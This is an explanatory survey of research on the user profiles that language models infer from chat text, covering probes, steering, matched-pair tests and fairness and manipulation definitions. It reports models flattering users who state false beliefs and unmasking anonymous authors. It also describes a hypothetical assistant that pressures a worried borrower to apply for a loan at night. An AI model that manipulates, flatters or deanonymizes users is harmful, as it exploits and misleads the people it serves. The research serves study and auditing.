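# Inferred user profiles in language models: manipulation, unequal treatment and what auditors can learn from them

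## How a language model forms a profile of its user

A large language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer people's messages. A good answer often depends on things the message leaves out, including the writer's age, gender, income, country, mood or reason for asking. Language models infer such things from small cues and can adjust their answers to fit, usually without mentioning it.

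Researchers use the term "user model" for what a language model internally represents about the person it is talking to. This representation may be false, and it may never come up in the conversation. A user model can improve an answer, as when an assistant explains an error message differently to a novice and to a professional programmer. It can also lead the assistant to feed a user's unfounded fears, or to give worse help to someone who seems unlikely to check the answer.

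### Why training rewards a guess about the writer

Training text comes from millions of people, and the next word depends on which of them is writing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of all writers are British and half American, and that the British continue "I'm moving to a new" with "flat" 60% of the time, the Americans 2% of the time. A predictor that ignores the writer can do no better than 31%. If the same writer spelled "colour" a few lines earlier, and this puts the chance of a British writer at 95%, the prediction for "flat" rises to 57%. In symbols:

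P(w | t) = Σₐ P(a | t) · P(w | t, a)

Here t is the text so far, w is a candidate for the next word, and a is a kind of author. Training penalises the model by −log P(w | t) for the word that came next, so a better estimate of P(a | t) reduces the penalty without anyone having to label the authors.

The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a trained network does not have to compute anything of that form. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes the more cautious claim that current models, while predicting words, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text.

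Pre-training of this kind rewards a guess about a person only as a means to prediction, but the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards acting on the guess. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Raters prefer different answers, so a model that can tell what sort of person is asking can score higher. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and adds that an accurate user model also makes it easier to win a high rating by exploiting gaps in the rater's judgement. The argument concerns incentives and does not establish how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from RLHF.

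### One message, from cue to answer

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an employee who wants help with a sick-leave email to her manager. She might write that she woke up with a fever again and can send the client handoff tonight.

The word "again" hints at a recurring illness, "client handoff" hints at the kind of job she has, and her offer to work through a fever hints at how she feels about her manager. A model can draw these inferences by combining small cues with general knowledge about workplaces, even though she doesn't directly describe her health or her rank. When Monteiro and colleagues had a language model write out its inferences from similar messages, one inference, with 78% confidence, was that the user may feel work pressure while sick.

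The model splits the user's message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the list for one token at one layer has 4,096 entries. No entry is labelled "ill" or "junior employee". Anything the model represents about the user is spread across many entries.

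The later layers turn those numbers into the draft. A draft that apologises at length and keeps the offer to work tonight presupposes an anxious subordinate, while one that gives only the dates does not. A model's revealed belief about a user is the user attribute that its answers presuppose. In a clearer example from Choi and colleagues, someone asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model recommends a dress, which presupposes that the user is a woman.

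Monteiro and colleagues obtained the 78% figure by instructing a model to draw conclusions about the user. This shows that the conclusion could be drawn from the text, but not that an assistant working on the email would have drawn it.

### Where a profile can live

"Profile" is a loose word for whatever a system holds about a user. It can refer to three things, and different people can look at each one.

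- The user model exists only in activations, while the model processes a conversation. Reading it takes white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. For a closed model only the developer has that. For an open-weight model anyone with the hardware does. The user, with black-box access, gets inputs and outputs and nothing else.
- Stored memory is text about the user that a product saves and places in later conversations. The major assistants let users read these items and delete them. The provider can read them too.
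- A provider may also run a classifier of its own, a separate program that estimates something from conversations or account data, for instance whether the account holder is a minor. The company has the output. The user learns of it if the company discloses it, or by noticing that the service has changed.

After a stored memory is deleted, the assistant can still make the same inference again from the next message. An assistant can also save its inferences to memory. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models that kept a written memory of a user over eight rounds of conversation. In 9 of the 12, the number of inferred attributes grew roughly in a straight line, often with little revision. The trial used two invented users and a prompt that told the models to preserve earlier entries, so the growth is partly a result of the experiment's design. Once a guess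 is in stored memory, the model receives it as text in later conversations, alongside things the user actually said.

### How much models can infer from ordinary text

The modern evidence begins with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers read 520 public Reddit profiles, with about eleven comments each, and labelled them for eight attributes, including sex, place of birth and income. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and worst on income (62.5%, on only 40 cases). To avoid exposing real users, the paper illustrates the cues with an invented comment that complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in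 Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

After a commercial anonymisation tool had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still inferred the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with attentive human readers, because the labels came from the researchers and not from the Reddit users themselves. The researchers also picked forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves, and scored only the attributes they were quite certain of. If someone had left no trace of their income, failing to infer it did not count against the model.

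The 2024 forum post *Language Models Model Us* avoids the problem with the labels by using dating-profile essays whose writers had stated their own demographics. GPT-3.5 received about 300 words from each of several hundred essays. The baseline returns the distribution in the population.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
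| Education | 79% | 56% |
| Age (30 and under, or over) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

The preferred measure was the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the truth. By that measure, the model's predictions of age and sexual orientation were no better than the baseline. Rescaling its probabilities afterwards brought the error for both well below the baseline, which suggests that the text contained some information about both traits but the model's confidence was poorly calibrated. Excluding essays with gendered words hardly changed the result for gender.

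Unlike dating profiles, most requests to a chatbot are not about the writer, and models infer the writer's traits from them much less accurately. Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. When asked directly for the user's gender, Llama-3.1-8B was right 56% of the time. That model is small and by now old, so the drop from 86% can't be attributed to the kind of text alone. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that the Reddit figures apply to everyday chat.

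Language models can sometimes infer a user's name as well as their attributes. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews that a machine-learning conference had never made public. On recent Reddit comments it found the username 31% of the time, with a rate of 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year and 2% for people with none. The model recognises writers whose work was probably in its training data. Once it has such a person's name, it can draw on whatever it learned about them in training, so the profile need not start from cues. People with little public writing are much harder to identify this way, but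 they are less protected if the model can search. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent full internet access and found that it could re-identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News at high precision.

Models can be highly accurate about people who leave traces and still invent much of what they say about everyone else. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, exactly three facts about a user and set them personal tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about the user rested on stereotype or on nothing. The tasks explain part of this. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires making things up, and on that task the rate reached 59%, against 27% for the gift. In ordinary use, too, models seldom limit their claims to what the evidence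 supports, and a wrong profile can shape an answer just as a right one can.

### Looking for a profile nobody asked for

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told a model to guess or gave it a task that required guessing. To learn what an assistant represents when it has no such instruction, researchers examine its answers or its activations.

A model's answers reveal beliefs about its user, but a single answer is weak evidence. Choi and colleagues note that models tend to assume by default that the user is American, so an answer that presupposes the United States may not be influenced by anything the user wrote. They therefore compare the model's answers when the prompt contains a cue about the user with its answers when the cue is missing.

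The simplest tool for analysing activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one attribute from them. To train one for gender, researchers collect activations from many conversations, label each conversation "male" or "female", and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues with 19 participants, which the forum post summarises, the accuracy of such probes rose from about 55% to about 80% as the conversations went on.

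A decoder is more flexible. It is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Researchers can give it the activations and ask, for example, whether the user is married. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this task as LatentQA. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a later design, trained on 78 user attributes and then tested on gender and age, which were excluded from training.

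Steering changes the activations that probes and decoders only read, to test whether the model's behaviour changes too. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for travel recommendations. Shifting the user's inferred income from middle to low, while leaving the text unchanged, makes the suggestions cheaper.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

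A user might mention night shifts and bus fares and then ask where to go on holiday. Someone who objects that "the AI profiled her as poor" could mean several things.

1. The attribute can be decoded: her apparent income is predictable from the activations.
2. The model uses it: that part of the activations plays a causal role in what the model computes.
3. The use changes the answer: she gets different suggestions from those she would otherwise have got.
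4. The change harms her.

Decoding is the easiest of these to demonstrate, but it is the weakest evidence that a model has formed a profile of its user. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used a small off-the-shelf tool to turn Reddit comments into lists of numbers. Simple classifiers could then predict the commenters' gender, country and age from those numbers better than a naive guess, even though the tool doesn't hold conversations or give advice. If a text contains traces of its author, almost any numerical summary of it will contain some of them too.

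Steering can test whether the model uses the attribute, which is a causal question. Holmov and colleagues compared two ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B. One pushed the raw activations along the average difference between two groups of users, and the other pushed along a direction learned for the purpose. Probes read the user's attributes almost equally well from both representations, but the raw push flipped only 21% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, compared with 13% for a random push and 78% for the learned one. A difference that a probe detects easily may therefore have little effect on the model's answers when used for steering. The learned push also flipped 37% of answers about attributes that the researchers had not targeted, which makes it harder to attribute any one effect to income alone.

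Pushing the model's activations changed its answers about the user, but this doesn't show that a remark about bus fares would change the holiday advice it gives her. The reported results also come from the strength of push that worked best, and the remark may move the activations much less. A matched-pair test checks the advice directly by sending the same request with only the cue changed and comparing the answers. But a difference between the answers wouldn't show that the model had represented her income, because the words "bus fares" might lead it to suggest coach trips by simple association.

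The same inference may help one user and harm another. A user who is short of money may be glad to see a list of cheaper hotels. Another may have mentioned bus fares because she runs a bus company, and she will never learn which hotels the assistant left out. The model's activations and answers could be identical in both cases.

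## When an inferred attribute changes the answer

A model may infer from a user's remark about bus fares that the user has a low income, and still suggest the same hotels it would suggest to anyone. The inference changes the answer only if the model's later layers use it for that request and the effect is large enough to change the words the model writes. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a hint of low income raises the probability of "hostel" from 10% to 30%, while "hotel" stays at 60%. A model that always picks the most likely word writes "hotel" with or without the hint.

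A cue such as "bus fares" can also change the answer by association, without the model inferring anything about the user. Most experiments on the subject can't easily separate this effect from the effect of an inferred attribute.

### Many cues, one direction

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) asked whether mentioning a job or a favourite sport moves a model's activations in the same direction as a plain statement of who the user is. They wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each dialogue also mentioned someone from a different group, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "rich". In the three larger of the four open-weight models they tested, the probes separated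 the groups almost perfectly.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to messages that contained only an indirect cue. When a user mentioned only a job, the probe's gender score correlated with the real share of women in that job, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and 0.82 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The class score correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.70 in GPT-OSS and 0.40 in Qwen3. For foods, sports, vehicles and similar items, they compared the scores with a survey of 398 Americans. The GPT-OSS scores ordered pairs of items as the respondents did about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class, compared with 50% by chance.

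This is good evidence that quite different cues shift the activations along a shared direction. But that direction might represent "this user is a woman" or something vaguer, like "this conversation has feminine associations". A probe trained on stated gender could respond to both.

A language model may infer a user's identity from stereotypes even when the user has stated a different one. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this with 14,000 conversations built from templates. For example, a simulated user says he is a man, then asks for advice over six rounds about stereotypically female interests such as clothing design. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe picked the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39% for non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests.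 In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe picked the stated identity much more often, except for gender, where it was wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

Before each reading, the researchers inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, or age), so the probe picked up a guess that the experiment had prompted. Gemma's readings also became more random as conversations without stereotypes went on, which is a reason to trust its figures less than Llama's.

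### How far the answers follow

The models' answers in these conversations changed much less than the probe readings. When users hadn't stated their identity and asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests drew out more stereotyped responses. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, Llama responded to a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. When users had stated their gender, only Gemma's answers shifted consistently, and the stereotyped gender appeared in an extra 8% to 26% of them.

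Career advice is a more consequential case. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) saying that the user practised a certain sport, to imitate stored memory. They then gave the model 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They report that GPT-5 chose the male-typed job 82.7% of the time for users with male-associated sports and 62.5% of the time for users with female-associated ones. However, the caption of their chart describes these figures as shares of *stereotypical* recommendations, in which case the 62.5% would count female-typed jobs and the gap would be 45 points instead of 20. When users instead asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context.

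This result doesn't show that GPT-5 inferred a gender and acted on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed open models' answers by steering them along the gender direction, but the questions were guessing games, such as whether the user's name was Luna or Max. They didn't steer the career advice, and outsiders can't inspect GPT-5's activations. The job suggestions may differ only because boxers and dancers appear near different jobs in the training text. The prompt also required a single job and included little except the sport to base it on.

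Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to connecting activations to answers by measuring both in the same conversations. For each of 50 scenarios, they had GPT-4o write matched five-turn dialogues. One version contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang, and another had neutral filler in the same places. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films. They measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral version, and what share of the films GPT-4o classed as associated with the cued group.

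The effect on recommendations was patchy. Across five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations every time, and cues associated with White users never did. To measure the internal shift, Yan and colleagues computed

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

where A is the list of activations at the last token of the request. The formula gives the size of the change that the cues make, relative to the size of the activations when the model gets the request without any conversation.

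For the Black-associated cues, scenarios with a larger internal shift also had a larger shift in recommendations. Across the models, the internal shift's correlation with the share of group-associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, and its correlation with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. The highest correlation overall was 0.87, for Asian-associated cues in Llama-3-8B. The relation does not hold where effects are small. In Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, adult-associated cues changed the recommendations, but the correlation was about zero. Yan and colleagues took their measurements at the ten layers that did most to reproduce the cued output when copied into the neutral run. This makes a correlation easier to find but doesn't guarantee one across scenarios.

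Real users give off several cues at once. When a dialogue combined two kinds, such as race and gender, the internal shift was roughly a weighted sum of the shifts that each kind produced alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the weighted sum scored 0.65 on average, against 0.44 for the better of the two shifts alone. The recommendations, however, changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate changes, perhaps partly because a list of five films can change only so much. But cues also altered each other's effects, which a test that varied race and gender separately would miss. In Llama, replacing White-associated cues with Black-associated ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 points when the other cues were female and by only 10 when they were male.

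### Taking the direction out

If the internal shift causes the change in recommendations, removing it should undo the change. Yan and colleagues averaged the shifts for one attribute into a single direction v, scaled to length 1, and subtracted it while the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer. Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along v exactly, and a larger α reverses that component's sign.

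The researchers tested 18 combinations of model, pair of cues and target attribute. Even at the best strength for each, the share of films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in only seven, and the other attribute's share stayed steady in only three of those. The most selective effect was in a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 points without changing the share of race-associated films. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points, but also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10.

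Most of the larger reductions needed an α of 4 or 5, which goes well beyond deleting the direction. The result from Qwen3-8B at α = 1 is more convincing, because race-associated films fell by 6 points while a perturbation of equal size in a random direction produced no fall. The direction therefore causes some of the shift, at least in that model.

This surgery usually worked better than a plain instruction to ignore demographics, as measured by the change in plots. But in four of Llama's six settings, the instruction lowered the share of group-associated films by 5 to 8 points, while the surgery didn't lower it at all.

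These results don't show that the models inferred anyone's race. A mention of Kwanzaa is both a cue to identity and a topic, so removing the "race" direction may only remove the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim a chain from cue to activation to recommendation, but not that the model identifies the user along the way.

### The topic or the person

In real conversations, the topic seems to account for most of the change in a model's answers. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used the PRISM conversations and a second, larger collection, both from participants who had reported their own demographics. They added questions about salary, medical care, legal matters, benefits and politics to each conversation, 50 of each kind, and recorded the answers of three open models.

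The groups did get different advice, and many of the differences were statistically significant. They were also tiny. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Two individual conversations, by contrast, could produce recommendations up to $20,000 apart. The comparison for Gemma 3 12B separates topic from group:

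| Two users who discussed | Average salary gap, same group | Average salary gap, different groups |
|---|---|---|
| the same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds roughly $170 to $190 to the gap, while changing the group adds at most $25. The models recommended higher salaries when users talked about luxury travel, and lower ones when they talked about budgets or job hunting. The models were also not very good at inferring users' attributes. Kimi K2.6, a far larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

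This greatly weakens the results from synthetic dialogues, in which researchers pack every turn with stereotypes, but it doesn't make the differences harmless. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower salary recommendations, even if the model infers nothing about their age. That doesn't settle whether the difference is wrong. Topic also explains only part of the differences, since including it in the statistical model reduced the influence of demographics by a median of only 15%. The setup is also artificial, because paid participants held the conversations and the researchers attached the same questions to all of them, so a salary question might follow a chat about pets.

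### When the answer stays the same

An internal difference can also leave the answer unchanged, which is harder to notice because the user has nothing to complain about. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for this in three small models. It derived an "expertise" direction by subtracting the average activations for novice-sounding sentences from those for expert-sounding ones. Pushing the activations towards "expert" made the models write at a higher reading level, so the direction can affect answers.

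Fuentes and Mueller then took 2,000 questions about work and added remarks like "For reference, I'm a woman." The expertise score varied with the stated race and gender, but the reading level of the answers hardly did. Both varied with stated income. The differences in expertise score don't simply mirror social prejudice, since Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users. Fuentes and Mueller note beside their main chart that differences between gender and race groups were not significant, so the evidence for a hidden race or gender bias is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

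These are small models. In an informal test, a single author tried something similar on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The author played two users over several turns without stating their class. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, the other about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same salary question, and only afterwards did the author ask the model to estimate each user's income. Gemini advised the first user to ask for about $147,500 and the second for about $145,000, a difference of about 2%. It then estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million a year and the second's at about $85,000, roughly a tenfold difference. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give an income figure but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as cues.

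The pattern was different for requests about taste. A chatty request for a book, with a smiling emoji, tended to get romance, while a blunt one tended to get science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions leaned towards safety and wellness for feminine-seeming users and towards surfing and nightlife for masculine-seeming users.

The test used few prompts, and the cues were confounded. For example, a cheerful message may call for a cheerful book whatever the writer's gender. Because the question about income came after the advice, it is also unclear whether the model had already estimated income when it gave the advice. Gemini may have combined "Aspen" and "boarding school" only when asked.

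### Does post-training decide when an inference counts?

The write-up of the informal test suggests, as a guess, that post-training (everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text) leaves social inferences in place and controls when they may influence an answer. Developers would have reason to train a model against using social class to set a salary, which looks like discrimination, but not against using it to pick a holiday, which looks like good service.

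There is decent evidence that the associations persist in models whose answers look fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name, which belonged to the applicant rather than the user. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% with Black-associated names. Inside the model, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer and collapsed only at the last one.

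Adding that difference back at the middle layers, magnified 40 times, turned nearly all of the approvals they tested for White-named applicants into denials. A change that large could disrupt decisions in ways that have little to do with race, and it rarely turned a denial into an approval. However, differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which is evidence that the denials weren't merely the result of such disruption. In a second experiment, which needed no access to activations, Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for new instructions for the underwriting model. Under one successful version, which told the model to judge applicants' social credibility partly by name and region, it approved 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. The model still had the association available, and changing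 its instructions was enough to make the association affect its decisions.

The guess also requires that a model can recognise an attribute without using it. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found some support for this in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off selected internal features reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions but left it as accurate at recognising the demographics that names suggest.

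It is much less certain that *post-training* produces the restraint. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help test this. Tripathy and Buckmann tried the version of Gemma-3-12B from before post-training, but it approved every application regardless of credit risk, which left no decisions to compare. The open models that changed their film recommendations had also been through post-training, so post-training alone doesn't stop a cue from affecting the answer. However, film recommendations may be an area where developers allow this. GPT-5's career suggestions are harder to reconcile with the guess, because they changed with the user's sport even though career advice is one of the areas where the informal test found little effect.

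Another possible explanation is relevance. A job has a going rate, so a competent human adviser who noticed the mention of Aspen would still name much the same salary. A request for "a book recommendation" gives the adviser only the person asking to base an answer on. If this explanation is right, nobody had to train the model not to use the inference when suggesting salaries, because it was of little use there.

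Separating the two explanations would require a request where the attribute is both relevant and sensitive, such as a question about how large a loan to apply for that doesn't state the user's income. The same model would have to be tested before and after post-training, with enough examples in the prompt for the earlier version to answer sensibly. If relevance explains the restraint, both versions should adjust the loan to the inferred income. If the guess is right, only the earlier version should, even though the later version's activations still distinguish the two users.

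## How to tell adaptation from discrimination and manipulation

When someone asks about refinancing a debt, their income is both sensitive and relevant. Suppose a user writes that payday isn't until Friday, that she is behind on two credit cards again, and that she wonders whether one loan to cover both would help. She never states her income, but her wording suggests that it is low. Compared with a user who seems comfortably off and asks the same thing, she might receive:

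- (a) simpler language, such as "interest" in place of "annual percentage rate";
- (b) the same loans, but with the cheaper ones first;
- (c) fewer options, say three loans instead of six;
- (d) pressure timed to her worry, so that when she mentions losing sleep, the assistant urges her to apply tonight.

A probe that reads "low income" from the activations can't show which of these responses wrongs her.

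*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that "discriminate" can mean to differentiate between groups or to do so unjustly. All four responses are differential treatment, which is the first, neutral sense. People who object to discrimination usually mean the second. Manipulation concerns how an influence works on someone, whatever group they belong to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Both terms also have legal definitions.

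### Would she approve if she knew?

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce offer a rule of thumb for separating legitimate ways of earning high ratings from exploitative ones. Under this rule, personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

Response (d) clearly fails, because few borrowers would agree to an assistant that waits until they can't sleep and then tells them to hurry. Response (a) probably passes, although a user who liked the simpler language might still resent learning that the assistant chose it because she sounded poor.

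For (b), the result depends on what "cheaper" means. A $6,000 loan at 12% a year costs $282 a month over two years or $133 a month over five, but the five-year loan costs about $1,230 more in total. A user who knew this might still want the smaller payment, but she would be unlikely to endorse a list that put the five-year loan first and simply called it the cheapest. For (c), she would need to know what the assistant had left out.

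An obvious objection is that nobody asks the user for her endorsement. In practice, a developer with an interest in the answer imagines it for her. One reply is that philosophers accept hypothetical endorsement elsewhere. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that autonomous people must be able in principle to reflect on their motives and endorse them, but needn't do so at every step.

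A more practical reply is to ask real users. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chat histories. The participants reacted more with curiosity than with distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable, typically because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the provider doing so. To be "fully informed", a user therefore has to know who profits. A borrower might accept (b) from a neutral assistant but reject it from one that earns a commission on the first loan in the list. The study only partly fills the gap, because participants judged the inferences and not the answers that the inferences had changed.

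People also endorse flattery. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) tested a related problem by having simulated users state a true or false belief before asking a factual question. For example, one user said that the earth was round and another said that it was flat, and both then asked whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for users who had stated a false belief. Jin and colleagues judge this kind of adaptation good for the user's immediate satisfaction but bad for society.

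A user who approves of a false answer without knowing it is false isn't fully informed, so a defender of the endorsement test can discount her approval. But this makes the test much harder to apply, because whoever applies it must already know the correct answer, and a question like "should I refinance?" may not have an agreed one. This defense also doesn't address users who want praise they know is hollow.

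### Would the answer change if only her income did?

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This must hold for every output y and every alternative value a′. A is the protected attribute, in this case income, and a is her actual income. X is everything else the system observes about her, such as her wording. U stands for background factors that neither A nor X causes. Ŷ is the system's output, and the subscript A←a′ marks the output it would have produced if her income had been a′.

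To compute the right-hand side, one estimates U from the evidence about her, changes her income, and works out the effects, including how she would have written and what answer she would have received. A matched-pair test skips these steps and changes only the cue.

Telling a system to ignore the attribute doesn't guarantee this kind of fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race and sets prices by colour, it overcharges them. In a simple linear model, it can remove the overcharge by taking race into account. Similarly, an assistant that never represented income could still give this borrower a shorter list because she mentioned payday.

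If income is the protected attribute, (a), (b) and (c) all fail, however much they help her. Jin and colleagues use almost the same comparison to define implicit personalisation, which occurs when changing the user's background changes the distribution of answers. They treat this as a fact about the model and make no moral judgement.

Income is legitimately relevant to a loan because it affects what a lender will approve and what the borrower can repay. Kusner and colleagues leave the choice of protected attributes to whoever applies their test, so one could protect race but not income. But if prejudiced employers turn away members of one race, race affects income. In a similar example, Kusner and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate prediction of loan default can fail the test, because race is one of the causes of default.

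Some variants of the formula let the attribute affect the output along some causal paths and not others. For example, race could be allowed to affect the answer through what the borrower can afford, but not through her dialect. Someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a related difficulty. Anyone applying the test must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. For example, this user might have sent exactly the same message if her income had doubled this morning, but if she had always earned twice as much, she might have no card debt and no reason to ask her question.

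The formula may also protect individuals less well than it seems to. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies the formula also satisfies demographic parity, which requires only that each group receive each output equally often. Rosenblatt also argues that any algorithm with demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy the formula. If this is right, an assistant could satisfy the formula while giving out short lists almost arbitrarily within each income group.

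### When the same answer is the unfair one

Treating everyone the same can fail people whose needs differ, yet most fairness tests reward it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as treating fairness as ignoring group differences. They built an alternative with 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. One asks whether a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the right answer distinguishes the hijab from the cap.

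The first measure is the share of such questions on which the model draws the correct distinction, so a model that treats everybody alike scores zero. The second measure drops when the model also draws distinctions where it shouldn't. The questions are about groups in the third person, so they don't test how a model treats the person asking.

Models may recognise relevant differences more often than their answers suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Across four benchmarks and ten models, results improved significantly when models had to identify the relevant differences before deciding.

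The same two steps help with the refinancing question. A low income changes which loans the borrower can get and how badly a missed payment would hurt her, but not whether she can understand an interest rate. So there is a reason for (b), while (a), which looks the most innocent, rests on a stereotype unless her message showed confusion.

A defender of equal treatment could reply that the help should be equally good, even if the words differ. Jin and colleagues tested something like this by requesting the same essays in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language learners, then grading the results with an automated scorer. They report a difference in quality for only one of seven models, the early model Alpaca, but by their stated significance threshold, the differences for five of the other six would count too. If quality is the standard, (a) is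 acceptable if the borrower ends up understanding her options as well as the richer user does, and (c) is unacceptable if the missing loans include a better one. However, the quality of advice about a five-year loan may not be clear until the loan ends.

Giving everyone the same answer isn't a neutral alternative to adaptation. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) observes that training on human feedback already fits a model to the few people who supply it. In one dataset the paper cites, five contractors provided half the data, so the answer everyone gets may be the one that a handful of contractors preferred.

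### Influence she cannot see

None of this explains what is wrong with (d), because (d) would be just as bad if the assistant did it to everyone. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The weaknesses include biases that most people share and personal circumstances such as being short of money.

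Their examples include banks that aim advertisements for high-interest loans at financially desperate people, and a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people with suspected depression at the hours when they probably feel worst. Response (d) does the same in a conversation.

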